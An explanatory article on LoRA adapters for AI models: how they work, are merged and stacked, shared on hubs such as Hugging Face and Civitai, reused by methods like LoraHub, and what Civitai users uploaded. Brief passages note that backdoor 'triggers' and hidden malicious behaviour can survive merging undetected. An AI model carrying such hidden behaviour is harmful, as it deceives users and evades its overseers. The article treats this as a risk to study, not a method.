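# How shared LoRA adapters spread capabilities and traits among AI models

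## What an adapter is and how it moves from one model to another

A LoRA adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large AI model behaves. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a training method that a Microsoft team published in 2021. One adapter might make an image generator draw in a particular painter's style, and another might make a language model better at writing database queries. The files are small enough to post on public websites, where other people download them and add them to their own copies of the same model. Skills, drawing styles, people's faces and hidden behaviors can spread between models this way. *Trait* here means any learned feature that one model can pass to another.

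A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications by numbers called weights, which are set during training. A *base model* is a large trained model that others build on, such as Stable Diffusion XL, which makes images from text, or Llama 3.1, a family of language models from Meta. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) notes that training one takes large clusters of machines and enormous amounts of data, which only a small number of organisations can afford. Most other people start from a base model with released weights and continue training it on a smaller set of their own examples. This is called *fine-tuning*, and it produces a *derivative model*. The term also covers models made by compressing a base model, averaging it with others or adding an adapter to it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes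 the people who do this work as a new layer of intermediaries between the makers of base models and the users.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so it produces a second complete set of weights as large as the first. A complete set that runs on its own is called a *checkpoint*. One checkpoint of GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2020, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a company with a hundred fine-tuned versions would have to store about 35 terabytes. LoRA began as a way to avoid storing so much data.

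### The low-rank update

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, give the rule in its usual form:

W' = W + sBA

W is one of the base model's weight matrices, a table of numbers with m rows and n columns. A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. The number r is the *rank*, which the trainer sets far smaller than m or n. The scale s is a single number that sets how large the update is.

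The input reaches the layer as a list of n numbers. Multiplying this list by A reduces it to r numbers, and multiplying those by B produces a list of m numbers. The layer multiplies that list by s and adds the result to W's output. At rank 16, the adapter's effect on this layer therefore depends on sixteen numbers computed from the input, and it can change the output in only sixteen independent directions, even if the output has thousands of numbers.

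Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from earlier findings that fine-tuning works even when the weights can change only within a small, random subspace. They guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix also has a low rank, and tested this on several language models. On a set of eight English-understanding tasks, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with a LoRA of 0.3 million trainable numbers, against a published 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million weights. This is good evidence that a low rank is enough for tasks of this kind, but weaker evidence for traits far from anything in the base model, which may well need a higher rank.

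Hu and colleagues set the scale s to α/r, where α is a constant that the trainer fixes at the start, so that trying different ranks does not require retuning the other settings each time. With α at 16, a rank-16 adapter has a scale of 1 and a rank-32 adapter has a scale of 0.5.

During training, the program adjusts only A and B and keeps the base weights W frozen. One reason is to save memory. The program has to store extra numbers for each weight it adjusts, such as the latest gradient (the direction in which to nudge that weight) and running averages of past gradients, but it doesn't need them for frozen weights. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of graphics memory per billion weights for full fine-tuning, or about 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model. With LoRA, a hobbyist can fine-tune a 7-billion-weight language model on a single 24-gigabyte consumer graphics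 card. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

The other reason, which matters more for sharing, is that if W never changes, A and B contain everything the training added. Anyone who already has the same W needs only those two small matrices to rebuild the trained model exactly. If training also changed W, the file would have to include the new W and would be as big as a checkpoint again. Hu and colleagues also start B at zero, so BA is zero at the first step. Training therefore starts from the unchanged base model, and the finished adapter contains the full difference between that model and the trained one.

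### How small the file is

The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 contains matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, which hold 16,777,216 weights each. A rank-16 LoRA for one of them consists of two smaller matrices, A and B, each with 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as the original. In general, a rank-r LoRA for an m-by-n matrix needs (m + n)r numbers instead of mn, so doubling the rank doubles the file size. At rank 2,048, the LoRA for this matrix would be as large as the matrix itself.

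Actual file sizes are consistent with this arithmetic. Li and colleagues report that adapters are often 1% to 2% of the size of the whole model. For image generators, *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 100 megabytes for a typical LoRA and often more than 5 gigabytes for a full model. Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 adapter was much smaller relative to the model, at 35 megabytes against 350 gigabytes, because they used rank 4 and adapted only two of the matrices in each attention block. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes, because the base has to be stored only once.

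### Loaded beside the base, or folded into it

One way to run an adapter is to keep it separate from the base weights W in memory, compute both contributions for each input and add them. Swapping adapters then takes moments and leaves the base model unchanged.

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, published a set of adapters in November 2026 that shows why people like this arrangement. It trained a separate adapter for Qwen3.8-27B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for each of three *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and feed the results back to it. らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), a Japanese news item that quotes the announcement, reports results for a harness called pi. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, the frozen model scored 39% without the adapter and 55% with it. With the adapter,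 it also used about half as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. A developer who changes harness changes the adapter and keeps the same 27 billion base weights.

The second way is to do the addition once, save W' in place of W and discard the adapter file. The result is a full checkpoint called a *merged model*. It runs as fast as the base model because there is nothing extra to compute. It also works in any software written for ordinary models, which Liu and colleagues count as a main advantage of the LoRA form. However, the merged file is as large as any other checkpoint, and a server that has merged an adapter cannot easily use different adapters for different users in the same batch.

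Merging also removes the boundary between adapter and base. Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B is the column (1, 2), A is the row (0.5, −1), and the scale is 1. Then BA has the rows (0.5, −1) and (1, −2), and the merged matrix has the rows (1.5, 1) and (4, 2). You can't tell from the merged matrix alone which part came from the adapter, because the same four numbers could come from a slightly different base and adapter, or from ordinary training with no adapter.

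The merged weights W' generally show no sign of the adapter's low rank. Trained weight matrices tend to have full rank, and adding a rank-16 matrix to a full-rank one nearly always gives another full-rank matrix. The difference W' − W does have low rank, but computing it requires the original weights W.

Someone who has the original base can subtract it from the merged weights to recover sBA. Hu and colleagues recommend a similar subtraction for switching tasks, in which one adapter's product is subtracted and the next one's is added. Recovering sBA this way requires knowing which base was used, and it works only if nothing else has changed the weights. If someone merged two rank-16 adapters, the subtraction gives a single matrix of rank up to 32, which can be split into two parts in infinitely many ways. If someone later fine-tuned the merged model or compressed it by rounding its weights,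 the result mixes the adapter with the later training or rounding error. Someone who has only the merged checkpoint cannot do the subtraction and has to rely on what the uploader wrote about which base and adapters went into it.

### Strength, stacking and trigger words

A user who loads an adapter can also choose how strongly to apply it. Image-generation programs usually offer this strength as a number next to the adapter's name. If the strength is λ, the rule becomes W' = W + λsBA. Setting λ to 0 gives the plain base model, 1 applies the adapter as its maker trained it, values in between weaken its effect, and values above 1 exaggerate it. The change in the weights is proportional to λ, but the change in the images is not, because the network passes each layer's result through nonlinear steps. Half strength may give a faint version of a style or barely any of it, so users usually try several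 values to find a good one. The scale s and the strength λ have the same effect in the formula, but the trainer fixes s during training, while the user picks λ afterwards and can change it for every image.

Since an adapter is only something to add, a user can add several:

W' = W + λ₁s₁B₁A₁ + λ₂s₂B₂A₂

Adding more than one adapter to the same base model is called *stacking*. Chen and colleagues give the example of combining a "cyberpunk style" adapter with a "celestial lighting" adapter, each with its own strength. The order in which they are added doesn't affect the sum. But the adapters were trained separately on the plain base model, and both change the same weights. Two adapters that work well alone can therefore worsen each other's results, and users commonly lower the strength of both when they stack them.

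A sum of LoRA adapters is itself a LoRA adapter. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and A₁ on top of A₂ turns two rank-16 adapters into one rank-32 adapter that does exactly what the pair did. So people can combine adapters without changing a base model. *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成* (林, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's team combined the three harness adapters into a single "super adapter" that works in all three programs, but it does not give the method. *Adapters* (Poth, Sterz and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library that can average adapters, for instance 30% of one and 70% of another. The library can average the adapters' outputs each time the model runs, or average their weights once beforehand. The second option takes no more compute to run than a single adapter.

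Adapters for image models often need a *trigger word* as well. An image model converts the prompt into lists of numbers, which its attention layers use to steer the picture. Suppose a trainer has thirty drawings of an invented cartoon fox and captions each one with a made-up word, say "zorvik", along with a plain description of the background and pose. Training adjusts A and B until the numbers for "zorvik" lead to that fox. Because the captions already describe the background and pose, the new word tends to become linked to whatever the drawings share that the captions don't mention. Someone who downloads the adapter reads the word on its page, types it into a prompt, and gets the fox in a new scene.

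Producing the fox usually takes both the adapter and the trigger word. "Zorvik" is a nonsense word to the base model without the adapter. With the adapter but without the word, the fox usually doesn't appear, though other animals may look somewhat fox-like because the changed weights affect every prompt. Adapters for a general style often have no trigger word, because their users want the effect in every output. Security researchers use "trigger" in a related sense, for a secret input that activates behaviour someone has hidden in a model's weights.

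### The hubs

An *adapter hub* is a website where people upload adapters for others to download. The first to specialise in them was AdapterHub, which researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, New York University, Cambridge and DeepMind opened in 2020. It is a year older than LoRA, and its first adapters were of another type, small extra layers inserted between the layers of a frozen language model. Like LoRA adapters, they were easy to share because they were small. Pfeiffer, Rücklé and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterHub*, calculated that two fully fine-tuned copies of BERT-Base, a common language model of the time, take up as much storage as 125 versions made with adapters. Contributors uploaded each adapter as a zipped file with a description of how it was made, and users could add it to a model with one line of code. Pfeiffer and colleagues noted that an adapter works only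 with the model it was trained on, so users of the site chose a model first and then saw the adapters that fitted it. By 2023 the project's software handled ten types of adapter, including LoRA, and could publish to Hugging Face as well as to its own site.

Hugging Face started in 2016 as a chatbot company and became the general host for AI models. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, and Liu and colleagues put the LoRA adapters among them in the hundreds of thousands. The whole site, including datasets and small web applications, gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of the year, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's autumn report. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users in 2025. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reported in August 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia was buying the company for $12.9 billion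 (*英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*).

Civitai, which Justin Maier founded in 2022, is mainly for people who make images. Its users post adapters and checkpoints for base models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, share images made with them, and can generate images on the site's servers. The site had 100,000 registered users in January 2023 and 3 million that November, and it was getting about 23 million visits a month by April 2024. Each adapter's page lists the base models it works with. Chen and colleagues observe that the site has far more LoRAs than base models, as one would expect if people build many small adapters on a few shared bases.

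### Descent and sideways transfer

Traits reach a model by two routes. One is *inheritance*. If somebody fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on legal documents, the new model keeps most of what the base could do, including its defects, because it started from the base's weights. If somebody else fine-tunes the legal model on tax law, the tax model inherits from the legal one in the same way. Such families can grow very large. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 170,000 derivatives, according to the autumn report that 凤凰网 summarised. The other route is *sideways transfer*, in which a trait passes between two models when neither descends from the other. Suppose a second person has trained an adapter on plain Llama 3.1 that makes it write good verse. If the owner of the legal model adds that adapter, the legal model can write verse too. Bacteria similarly pick up genes from neighbours as well as from the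 cell they split from. The legal model's weights are W + D, where D is everything its own fine-tuning changed, and adding the adapter makes them W + D + sBA. The second person trained BA on W alone, so the transfer works to the extent that D leaves intact the parts of the model that BA relies on. Shared ancestry makes this likely, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

### Uploaded, downloaded, used, merged

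Claims that an adapter has "spread" often lump together four events that leave very different traces. The first is the upload, which shows that somebody made the adapter and thought it worth posting, but little else. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, says that 85.6% of models of all kinds had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A count of uploads therefore mostly measures files that hardly anyone downloaded.

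Downloads are a better sign of interest, but they are still a poor measure of how many people use an adapter. Software can download an adapter automatically whenever a program starts on a fresh machine, so one busy server may produce thousands of downloads. A hobbyist may download the file once and run it every day for a year.

An adapter is used when its numbers enter the calculation and shape an output. Most use happens on private computers, where no hub can count it. But when a hub generates images on its own servers, as Civitai does, it can record which adapters went into each image. The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of uses. Many people, for example, download a file and never load it.

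Merging leaves the least trace of an adapter's spread. Once someone merges an adapter into a checkpoint and uploads the result under a new name, later downloads count towards that name, and the adapter's own page shows no change however many people use the merged model. Those people may not know the adapter is there, and without the original base model to subtract, neither they nor the hub can identify it in the merged weights. An adapter's download count can therefore badly understate how many models carry its trait. It can also overstate how many people chose the adapter.

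## LoraHub and the reuse of strangers' adapters

Beyond using adapters for their intended tasks, researchers have tried to combine several people's adapters into a model that can do a task none of the adapters covers. If this worked reliably, a skill that someone uploaded to a hub for one purpose could turn up in models built for many others. *LoraHub* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for this that later studies use as a standard comparison.

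### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned models

The idea builds on earlier work with whole checkpoints. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and called the difference a *task vector*. For a LoRA adapter, the task vector is sBA. Adding the task vectors for two image-classification tasks to one model gave, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialised models. Subtracting a task vector could also remove a behaviour. When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

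"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also tested strangers' models, using 427 Hugging Face checkpoints compatible with the language model T5-base. The researchers fine-tuned T5-base for each of four text-classification tasks, then added whichever stranger's task vector helped most on held-out examples. Average accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 78.6%.

Changes from different people can also push the same weight in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a widely used remedy, and *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes its steps. TIES first sets each model's smallest changes to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If three models change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, a plain average gives about +0.13. TIES drops the −0.4 and averages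 the other two, which gives +0.4.

### LoraHub step by step

Task arithmetic and TIES do not specify how strongly to apply each change. LoraHub sets these strengths using a few examples of the new task, an approach called *adaptive merging*.

Huang and colleagues started from FLAN-T5-large, a Google language model with about 780 million weights. Google had trained it on a large collection of tasks, and they took nearly 200 of these as the source of their adapters, all of rank 16. For each new task they had five examples with correct answers, and LoraHub then works as follows:

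1. Draw 20 adapters at random from the collection.
2. Give each adapter a weight, which starts at zero, and combine all 20 into one adapter.
3. Add the combined adapter to the model, run the five examples, and compute the *loss*, a number that falls as the model gives the correct answers a higher probability. A small penalty on large weights discourages extreme settings.
4. Change the weights and try again, for up to 40 rounds, then keep the best setting.

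An evolutionary search chooses the weights in step 4. It draws a batch of settings at random around its current best guess, scores each one, and moves the guess towards the settings that scored well. The search uses only the scores, so it doesn't have to calculate or store gradients. LoraHub used about 5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 34 gigabytes for training a new LoRA in the same test, and took less than a minute per task on one data-centre graphics card.

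### The combining formula

Step 2 does not add the adapters' changes together in the usual way. LoraHub adds up the A matrices, adds up the B matrices, and then multiplies the two totals. For two adapters, leaving out the scale s, the combined change to a layer is:

M = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂)

Multiplying this out gives:

M = w₁²B₁A₁ + w₂²B₂A₂ + w₁w₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The plain weighted sum of the two changes would be w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂. A practical advantage of LoraHub's version is that it combines 20 rank-16 adapters into another rank-16 adapter, while a plain sum would have a rank of up to 320.

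Because the weights are squared, a weight of 0.5 leaves an adapter's own change at a quarter of its strength. The search may also choose negative weights, but their squares are positive, so LoraHub cannot subtract an adapter's own change the way Ilharco and colleagues subtracted toxicity.

The cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, combine one adapter's B with the other's A. Training fitted B₁ to the sixteen numbers that A₁ produces. In B₁A₂ it receives A₂'s numbers instead, so there is no general reason for the result to be useful. With 20 adapters, there are 380 cross terms and 20 matched pairs.

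The cross terms also depend on how training happens to split each adapter's change between B and A. In a layer with a single weight, every matrix is one number. Suppose the first adapter has B₁ = 2 and A₁ = 1, the second has B₂ = 1 and A₂ = 3, and each adapter is weighted by 0.5. The plain sum is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, while LoraHub's formula gives 1.5 × 2 = 3. If training had instead produced B₁ = 4 and A₁ = 0.5, the first adapter would still change the model by 2 and the plain sum would still be 2.5, but LoraHub's formula would give 2.5 × 1.75 = 4.375. Two adapters that behave identically when used alone can therefore give different results when LoraHub combines them with the same other adapter. The method can still work because the search scores the finished combination and rejects settings in which the cross terms do harm.

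### The result on 27 tasks

Huang and colleagues tested LoraHub on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 tasks that were difficult for language models of the time, such as logic puzzles and questions about dates. They ran each method three times with different sets of five examples. LoraHub averaged 34.7%, compared with 27.0% for the plain model with no examples. Putting the five examples in the prompt gave 37.3%, and training a new LoRA on them gave 37.7%.

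LoraHub clearly helped, but it did a little worse than the two obvious alternatives. Its advantage over putting examples in the prompt is that the model reads about 112 tokens per question instead of about 598, a saving that adds up when a task is run thousands of times.

The gain over the plain model was also uneven, with about 70% of it coming from three of the 27 tasks, on which the plain model had scored 0%, 0% and 6.7%. These are multiple-choice tasks with two or three options, so random guessing would have scored far higher. The plain model probably gave its answers in a form that the exact-match scoring rejected, and the adapters may mostly have taught it the expected form. LoraHub did worse than the plain model on ten of the other tasks, though usually by a small margin.

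Huang and colleagues point out that LoraHub's best run out of three averaged 41.2%, slightly ahead of a new LoRA's best at 40.9%. But a user with five examples can't tell which run is best, so the averages are the fairer comparison. Most of the variation between runs came from which 20 adapters were drawn. In a separate test, the team added an adapter trained on the target task to the pool, and the search gave it the largest weight, so the search can pick out a relevant adapter when there is one.

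### The marketplace

Huang and colleagues wanted LoraHub to lead to a marketplace where people could share or sell adapters without handing over their training data. Software would pick and combine adapters for each buyer's task, and the buyer wouldn't need a graphics card.

The LoraHub experiment could not show whether such a marketplace would work, because its adapters were very different from those that strangers upload. One team had trained them all for the same base model, at the same rank and with the same settings, on tasks from a curated collection.

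### 958 adapters from Hugging Face

For the missing test, Liu and colleagues collected LoRAs that users had uploaded for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of the 8-billion-weight model. After removing files with no licence information, an unsuitable format or corrupted numbers, they had 958, with ranks from 4 to 512. At least half of the contributors had uploaded a single adapter, and one had uploaded 99.

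They chose 62 tasks, including science questions, sorting Stack Overflow posts, spotting complaints in tweets, and judging whether one sentence follows from another in six languages. They allowed themselves 100 examples per task. Anyone with examples for tuning the weights could use the same examples to train a new LoRA, so they trained one for every task and used its score as the baseline, a comparison that earlier work had often left out.

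The plain model averaged 46.7% over the 62 tasks, and the new LoRAs averaged 65.7%. The table gives the averages for several merging methods, first with hub adapters only and then with the new LoRA added.

| Method | Hub adapters only | Hub adapters plus the new LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 30 adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| TIES, 30 adapters | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| LoraHub, 30 adapters | 56.3% | 66.3% |
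| AdaMerging, 30 adapters | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' own method, 30 adapters | 65.2% | 67.5% |

AdaMerging tunes the weights by gradient descent. Liu and colleagues' own method does too, but it starts from the 30 adapters that score best on the task's examples and gives each adapter a separate weight for every matrix it changes.

Using only hub adapters, LoraHub beat the plain model by almost ten points, consistent with the gain Huang and colleagues had found. But it trailed a new LoRA by more than nine points, and no method in the table caught up without including that LoRA. With it included, the best method gained 1.8 points.

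Even that small gain did not seem to come from the hub adapters. Liu and colleagues replaced every number in them with random numbers of a similar size, left the new LoRA intact, and merged again. The average was 67.2%, compared with 67.5% for the real adapters. Random numbers contain no skills, so nearly all of the 1.8-point gain must have come from something other than the knowledge in the uploaded adapters.

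They explain this by arguing that merging acts as *regularisation*, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting the quirks of its training examples. A LoRA trained on so few examples can easily pick up such quirks. Merging changes how strongly each part of the LoRA applies and mixes in unrelated changes, which may dilute the quirks more than the skill. To test this, they trained new LoRAs with three standard regularisers: randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training, pulling its weights towards zero, and using smaller batches of examples. The best of these reached 65.9%, compared with 67.2% from merging. They conclude that merging regularises in some more effective way.

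That part of the argument is weaker than the random-number result. Ordinary regularisers failed to reproduce the gain, which is at least as consistent with the gain coming from some other source. One candidate is the extra tuning, since a merging method can strengthen the new LoRA in some matrices and weaken it in others, and ordinary training has no separate step for this.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the study with Qwen3-4B, a smaller Alibaba model, and 1,956 adapters for it. Reuse did better in a rerun with only ten examples per task. LoRAs trained on so little data averaged 54.6%, while LoraHub reached 58.7% by combining such a LoRA with hub adapters. Real hub adapters also did better than random ones there. A stranger's adapter can add more when someone has less data, and LoraHub's original test used only five examples.

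### When skills did transfer

Liu and colleagues did find conditions under which merging passed on real skills. They replaced the pool of hub adapters with the LoRAs they had trained for the 62 tasks. For each task, they merged its own LoRA with the LoRAs from other tasks that scored best on it, and this consistently beat merging with hub adapters. When they left out the five most helpful LoRAs, then ten, fifteen and twenty, the advantage shrank each time until the remaining LoRAs did about as well as random numbers.

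A skill therefore transferred when the pool contained an adapter for a closely related task, and the benefit disappeared quickly as the tasks became less alike. Some of the 62 tasks are very closely related, such as the same sentence-judging task in German and French. Research pools often include such similar tasks, which probably explains why earlier papers reported larger gains. Close matches were rare among the hub's 958 adapters.

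Choosing adapters separately for each question can help, but a good match is still necessary. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) runs each question through every adapter and picks those that push the model's internal numbers in the same direction as they do on their own training examples. On 48 tasks with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, this averaged 56.9, against 50.5 for LoraHub's single fixed mixture and 62.7 for always using the adapter trained for the question's own task. All the adapters in this test came from one research group and had the same rank. The method also needs samples of each adapter's training data, which uploaders often do not provide.

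Combining adapters also works poorly when a new task requires two skills in sequence. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where those spouses live, then combined the two and asked where a person's spouse lives. Across six models with 3 to 70 billion weights, accuracy ranged from 1% to 8.8%.

They prove why this fails in a much simplified model with a single layer. The first adapter changes the answer to "who is this person's spouse?" and the second changes the answer to "where does this spouse live?". The two-step question partly resembles both, so both changes take partial effect, and the model blends the two answers instead of using the first to find the second. Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1% when the team added worked examples of two-step reasoning about other, invented people to both adapters' training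 data, so both adapters had already practised the kind of task they were combined to do. A stranger who uploads an adapter doesn't know which combinations other people will want, so has no reason to include such practice.

### An audit of what the hub offers

Poor matches are one problem with public adapters, and faulty or mislabelled files are another. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and for version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from the French company Mistral. They took 40 search results at random for each and applied two checks. The adapter's configuration file had to name exactly that base model, and the total change to the weights had to be larger than a minimum size. (They measured the size by squaring every number the adapter adds to the weights, summing the squares and taking the square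 root.)

Six of the 80 adapters passed, all of them for Llama. Eighteen failed to load. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model from the one in the search, and 11 barely changed the weights.

The 6 in 80 mainly reflects how often a person who picks from search results gets an adapter that doesn't fit, not how many files are broken. An adapter for version 0.2 of the Mistral model fails this check but may work well on version 0.2, and 26 of the 27 Mistral adapters that loaded were for some other base. The near-empty adapters are more clearly faulty, and they made up 10 of the 35 Llama adapters that loaded. Their uploaders may have saved them after little or no training, when B was still close to its starting value of zero.

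Liu and colleagues' filter would have missed both problems, so some of their 958 adapters may have been empty or made for a different Llama. That could explain part of the disappointing result for methods that pick adapters at random, but less of the result for methods that first test each adapter on the task.

Aharon and colleagues then merged four adapters that had passed the checks, one each for maths, code, general language tasks and medicine. They compared *naive merging*, which adds all four changes at full strength, with task arithmetic at half strength (0.5) and with TIES.

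| Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | School maths (GSM8K) | Writing Python (HumanEval) | Competition maths (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Four adapters, full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Four adapters, half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| Four adapters, TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |

Naive merging lowered the model's scores by about 10 points in school maths and 18 in programming, even though one of the four adapters was for maths and another for code. Merging at half strength or with TIES avoided the loss in school maths, but both methods still left the model worse at programming than it had been with no adapters.

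The adapters did not do much better when used one at a time. The code adapter lowered the programming score from 62.8% to 59.8%. The maths adapter raised the competition score by one point (five problems out of 500), which is within the margin of error, and lowered the school-maths score by almost five points. The team's search for the best strength for each adapter on school maths gave −0.5 for the maths adapter, which means subtracting half of it.

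An adapter's title is a poor guide to what it improves, even when the file is sound. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) reports the same mismatch across several base models and LoRA settings. It was clearest for adapters meant to improve instruction-following, which often did not improve scores on a test with strict, automatically checkable instructions.

### One adapter for the wrong base

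One of the adapters that failed the audit was described on its page as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed the earlier Llama 3. Aharon and colleagues added it to the four sound adapters. In the run they used for this comparison, the score on school maths fell from 61.5% with the four alone to 38.1% with the fifth added. They attributed the drop to the fifth adapter having been fitted to different model weights. Adding an almost empty adapter to the same four lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

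The mismatch may not account for all of the damage. The audit measured a total change of 46 from the Llama 3 adapter, compared with 1.1 to 16.6 from each of the four sound adapters. An adapter that large might have overwhelmed the others even if it had been made for the right base model. Testing it alone on both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 would separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the adapter's size.

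A user might not notice the problem. Aharon and colleagues compared the model's next-word predictions on ten short prompts with and without each adapter, and the Llama 3 adapter looked no more unusual than the working ones. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are similar enough that the model still wrote fluently, and the loss appeared only on longer tests. They did find the problem by checking the configuration file, but neither check would detect hidden malicious behaviour, some of which survives merging.

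### What this means for skills

These results concern reusing adapters for new tasks. They don't cast doubt on loading one adapter on the base it was trained for and using it for its intended job, as with Hugging Face's harness adapters for Qwen3.8-27B. So far, a skill passes from one language model to another mainly when a person wants that skill, knows which adapter provides it and knows which base the adapter needs. There is little sign of skills spreading through a general pool of adapters from which software picks the useful parts.

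The main alternative to reusing a stranger's adapter is training a new one. Liu and colleagues trained theirs in 400 steps on 80 examples, with 20 more to choose the best version, which was enough to match or beat merging up to 30 adapters from a pool of almost a thousand. Someone with that many examples has little reason to search a hub, check each adapter's base model and test whether it works as described. A stranger's adapter is worth the trouble mainly when the user could not easily train an equivalent, for instance because the training data are private, expensive or very large.

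The LoraHub marketplace was meant for those cases, since its sellers would keep their data and share only the adapter. But sellers would have to state the exact base model, describe the training data and report test scores for buyers to find the rare close match. On Hugging Face, such information was too sparse for Liu and colleagues even to work out why the adapters they merged had helped so little.

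## What Civitai's adapters carried, 2022 to 2024

The LoraHub experiments used adapters meant to improve language models at particular tasks. Civitai's adapters change how a picture looks and who or what it shows. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed what the site's users posted from late November 2022 to December 2024.

### Records of 40 million images

Wagner and Cetinic used Civitai's API, which lets programs request records from the site, to collect data on 40,630,560 images that users had posted publicly. The data for each image include the date, the number of likes, a rating for explicitness, and the settings that produced it, such as the prompt, the checkpoint and any adapters.

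A second dataset covers 231,252 models and adapters. It lists their download counts, compatible base models, the tags their makers chose, and whether each file is flagged as imitating a real person. The researchers also downloaded adapter files and extracted the metadata that training software often writes into them, which can include the captions of the training images.

Adapters made up 94% of the files, and checkpoints made up about 4%. The rest were aids such as pose guides and saved workflows. The adapter count includes *textual inversions* as well as LoRAs. A textual inversion adds a new word to the model's vocabulary without changing the model's weights. Training finds the numbers representing that word that best reproduce a set of example pictures. The file is tiny, but the word can only produce things the model can already draw.

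The survey covers only what people posted, not the pictures they kept private, which may be of different kinds.

### What people uploaded and what they downloaded

Half of the files had the tag "character", 32% had "anime" and 29% had "woman". About 21% of the files tagged "woman" also had the tag "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man". Tags are only a rough guide to what an adapter does, though. Even adapters for a drawing style often have the tag "female", and Wagner and Cetinic suspect that makers add popular tags so that more people find their files.

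They also listed the 30 adapters with the most downloads on 19 January 2025. Judging by titles and tags, these fall into five groups:

| What the adapter carries | Number of the 30 | Most-downloaded example | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults to avoid | 10 | EasyNegative | 594,253 |
| General adjustments, such as detail or contrast | 5 | Detail Tweaker LoRA | 480,344 |
| Drawing and rendering styles | 5 | Not Artists Styles for Pony Diffusion | 520,245 |
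| Nudity, sexual poses and anatomy | 6 | A "nudifying" LoRA for Stable Diffusion XL | 363,060 |
| Women's faces and hairstyles | 4 | Doll Likeness | 234,248 |

EasyNegative and badhandv4 are textual inversions used in the negative prompt, which lists things to keep out of the picture. EasyNegative condenses many common faults into one word that users type there, and badhandv4 targets malformed hands. Detail Tweaker is a LoRA that adds fine detail at a positive strength and removes it at a negative one. Another adapter makes people look older or younger in the same way. Style adapters include Chinese ink painting, manga line drawing and small toy figures.

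Judging by their titles, none of the 30 is for a single named character, although characters dominate the uploads. Few users want any one character, but almost anyone who makes pictures can use a detail enhancer. Older files have also had longer to collect downloads, and at least 22 of the 30 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which came out in 2022. A trait can therefore be common on the site because thousands of people each uploaded their own version of it, or because hundreds of thousands downloaded the same file.

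About 15% of the adapters were flagged as imitating an identifiable person, but no named person is among the top 30. To identify these people, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file titles and asked three language models for each person's country, gender and professions. They kept an answer only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. Actors were the largest group among both women and men. Adult performers came second among the women and public figures second among the men. The method can recognise only people with a public record, so it misses adapters of private individuals. In 2025, Civitai banned all adapters that imitate real people.

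### The rise in explicit images

Civitai gives each image one of five ratings, from PG to XXX, that loosely follow American film ratings. Wagner and Cetinic count every image rated above PG as *not safe for work* (NSFW), so the category includes mildly suggestive pictures as well as pornography.

| Month | Images posted | Share rated above PG |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 3,451 | 12% |
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 41% |
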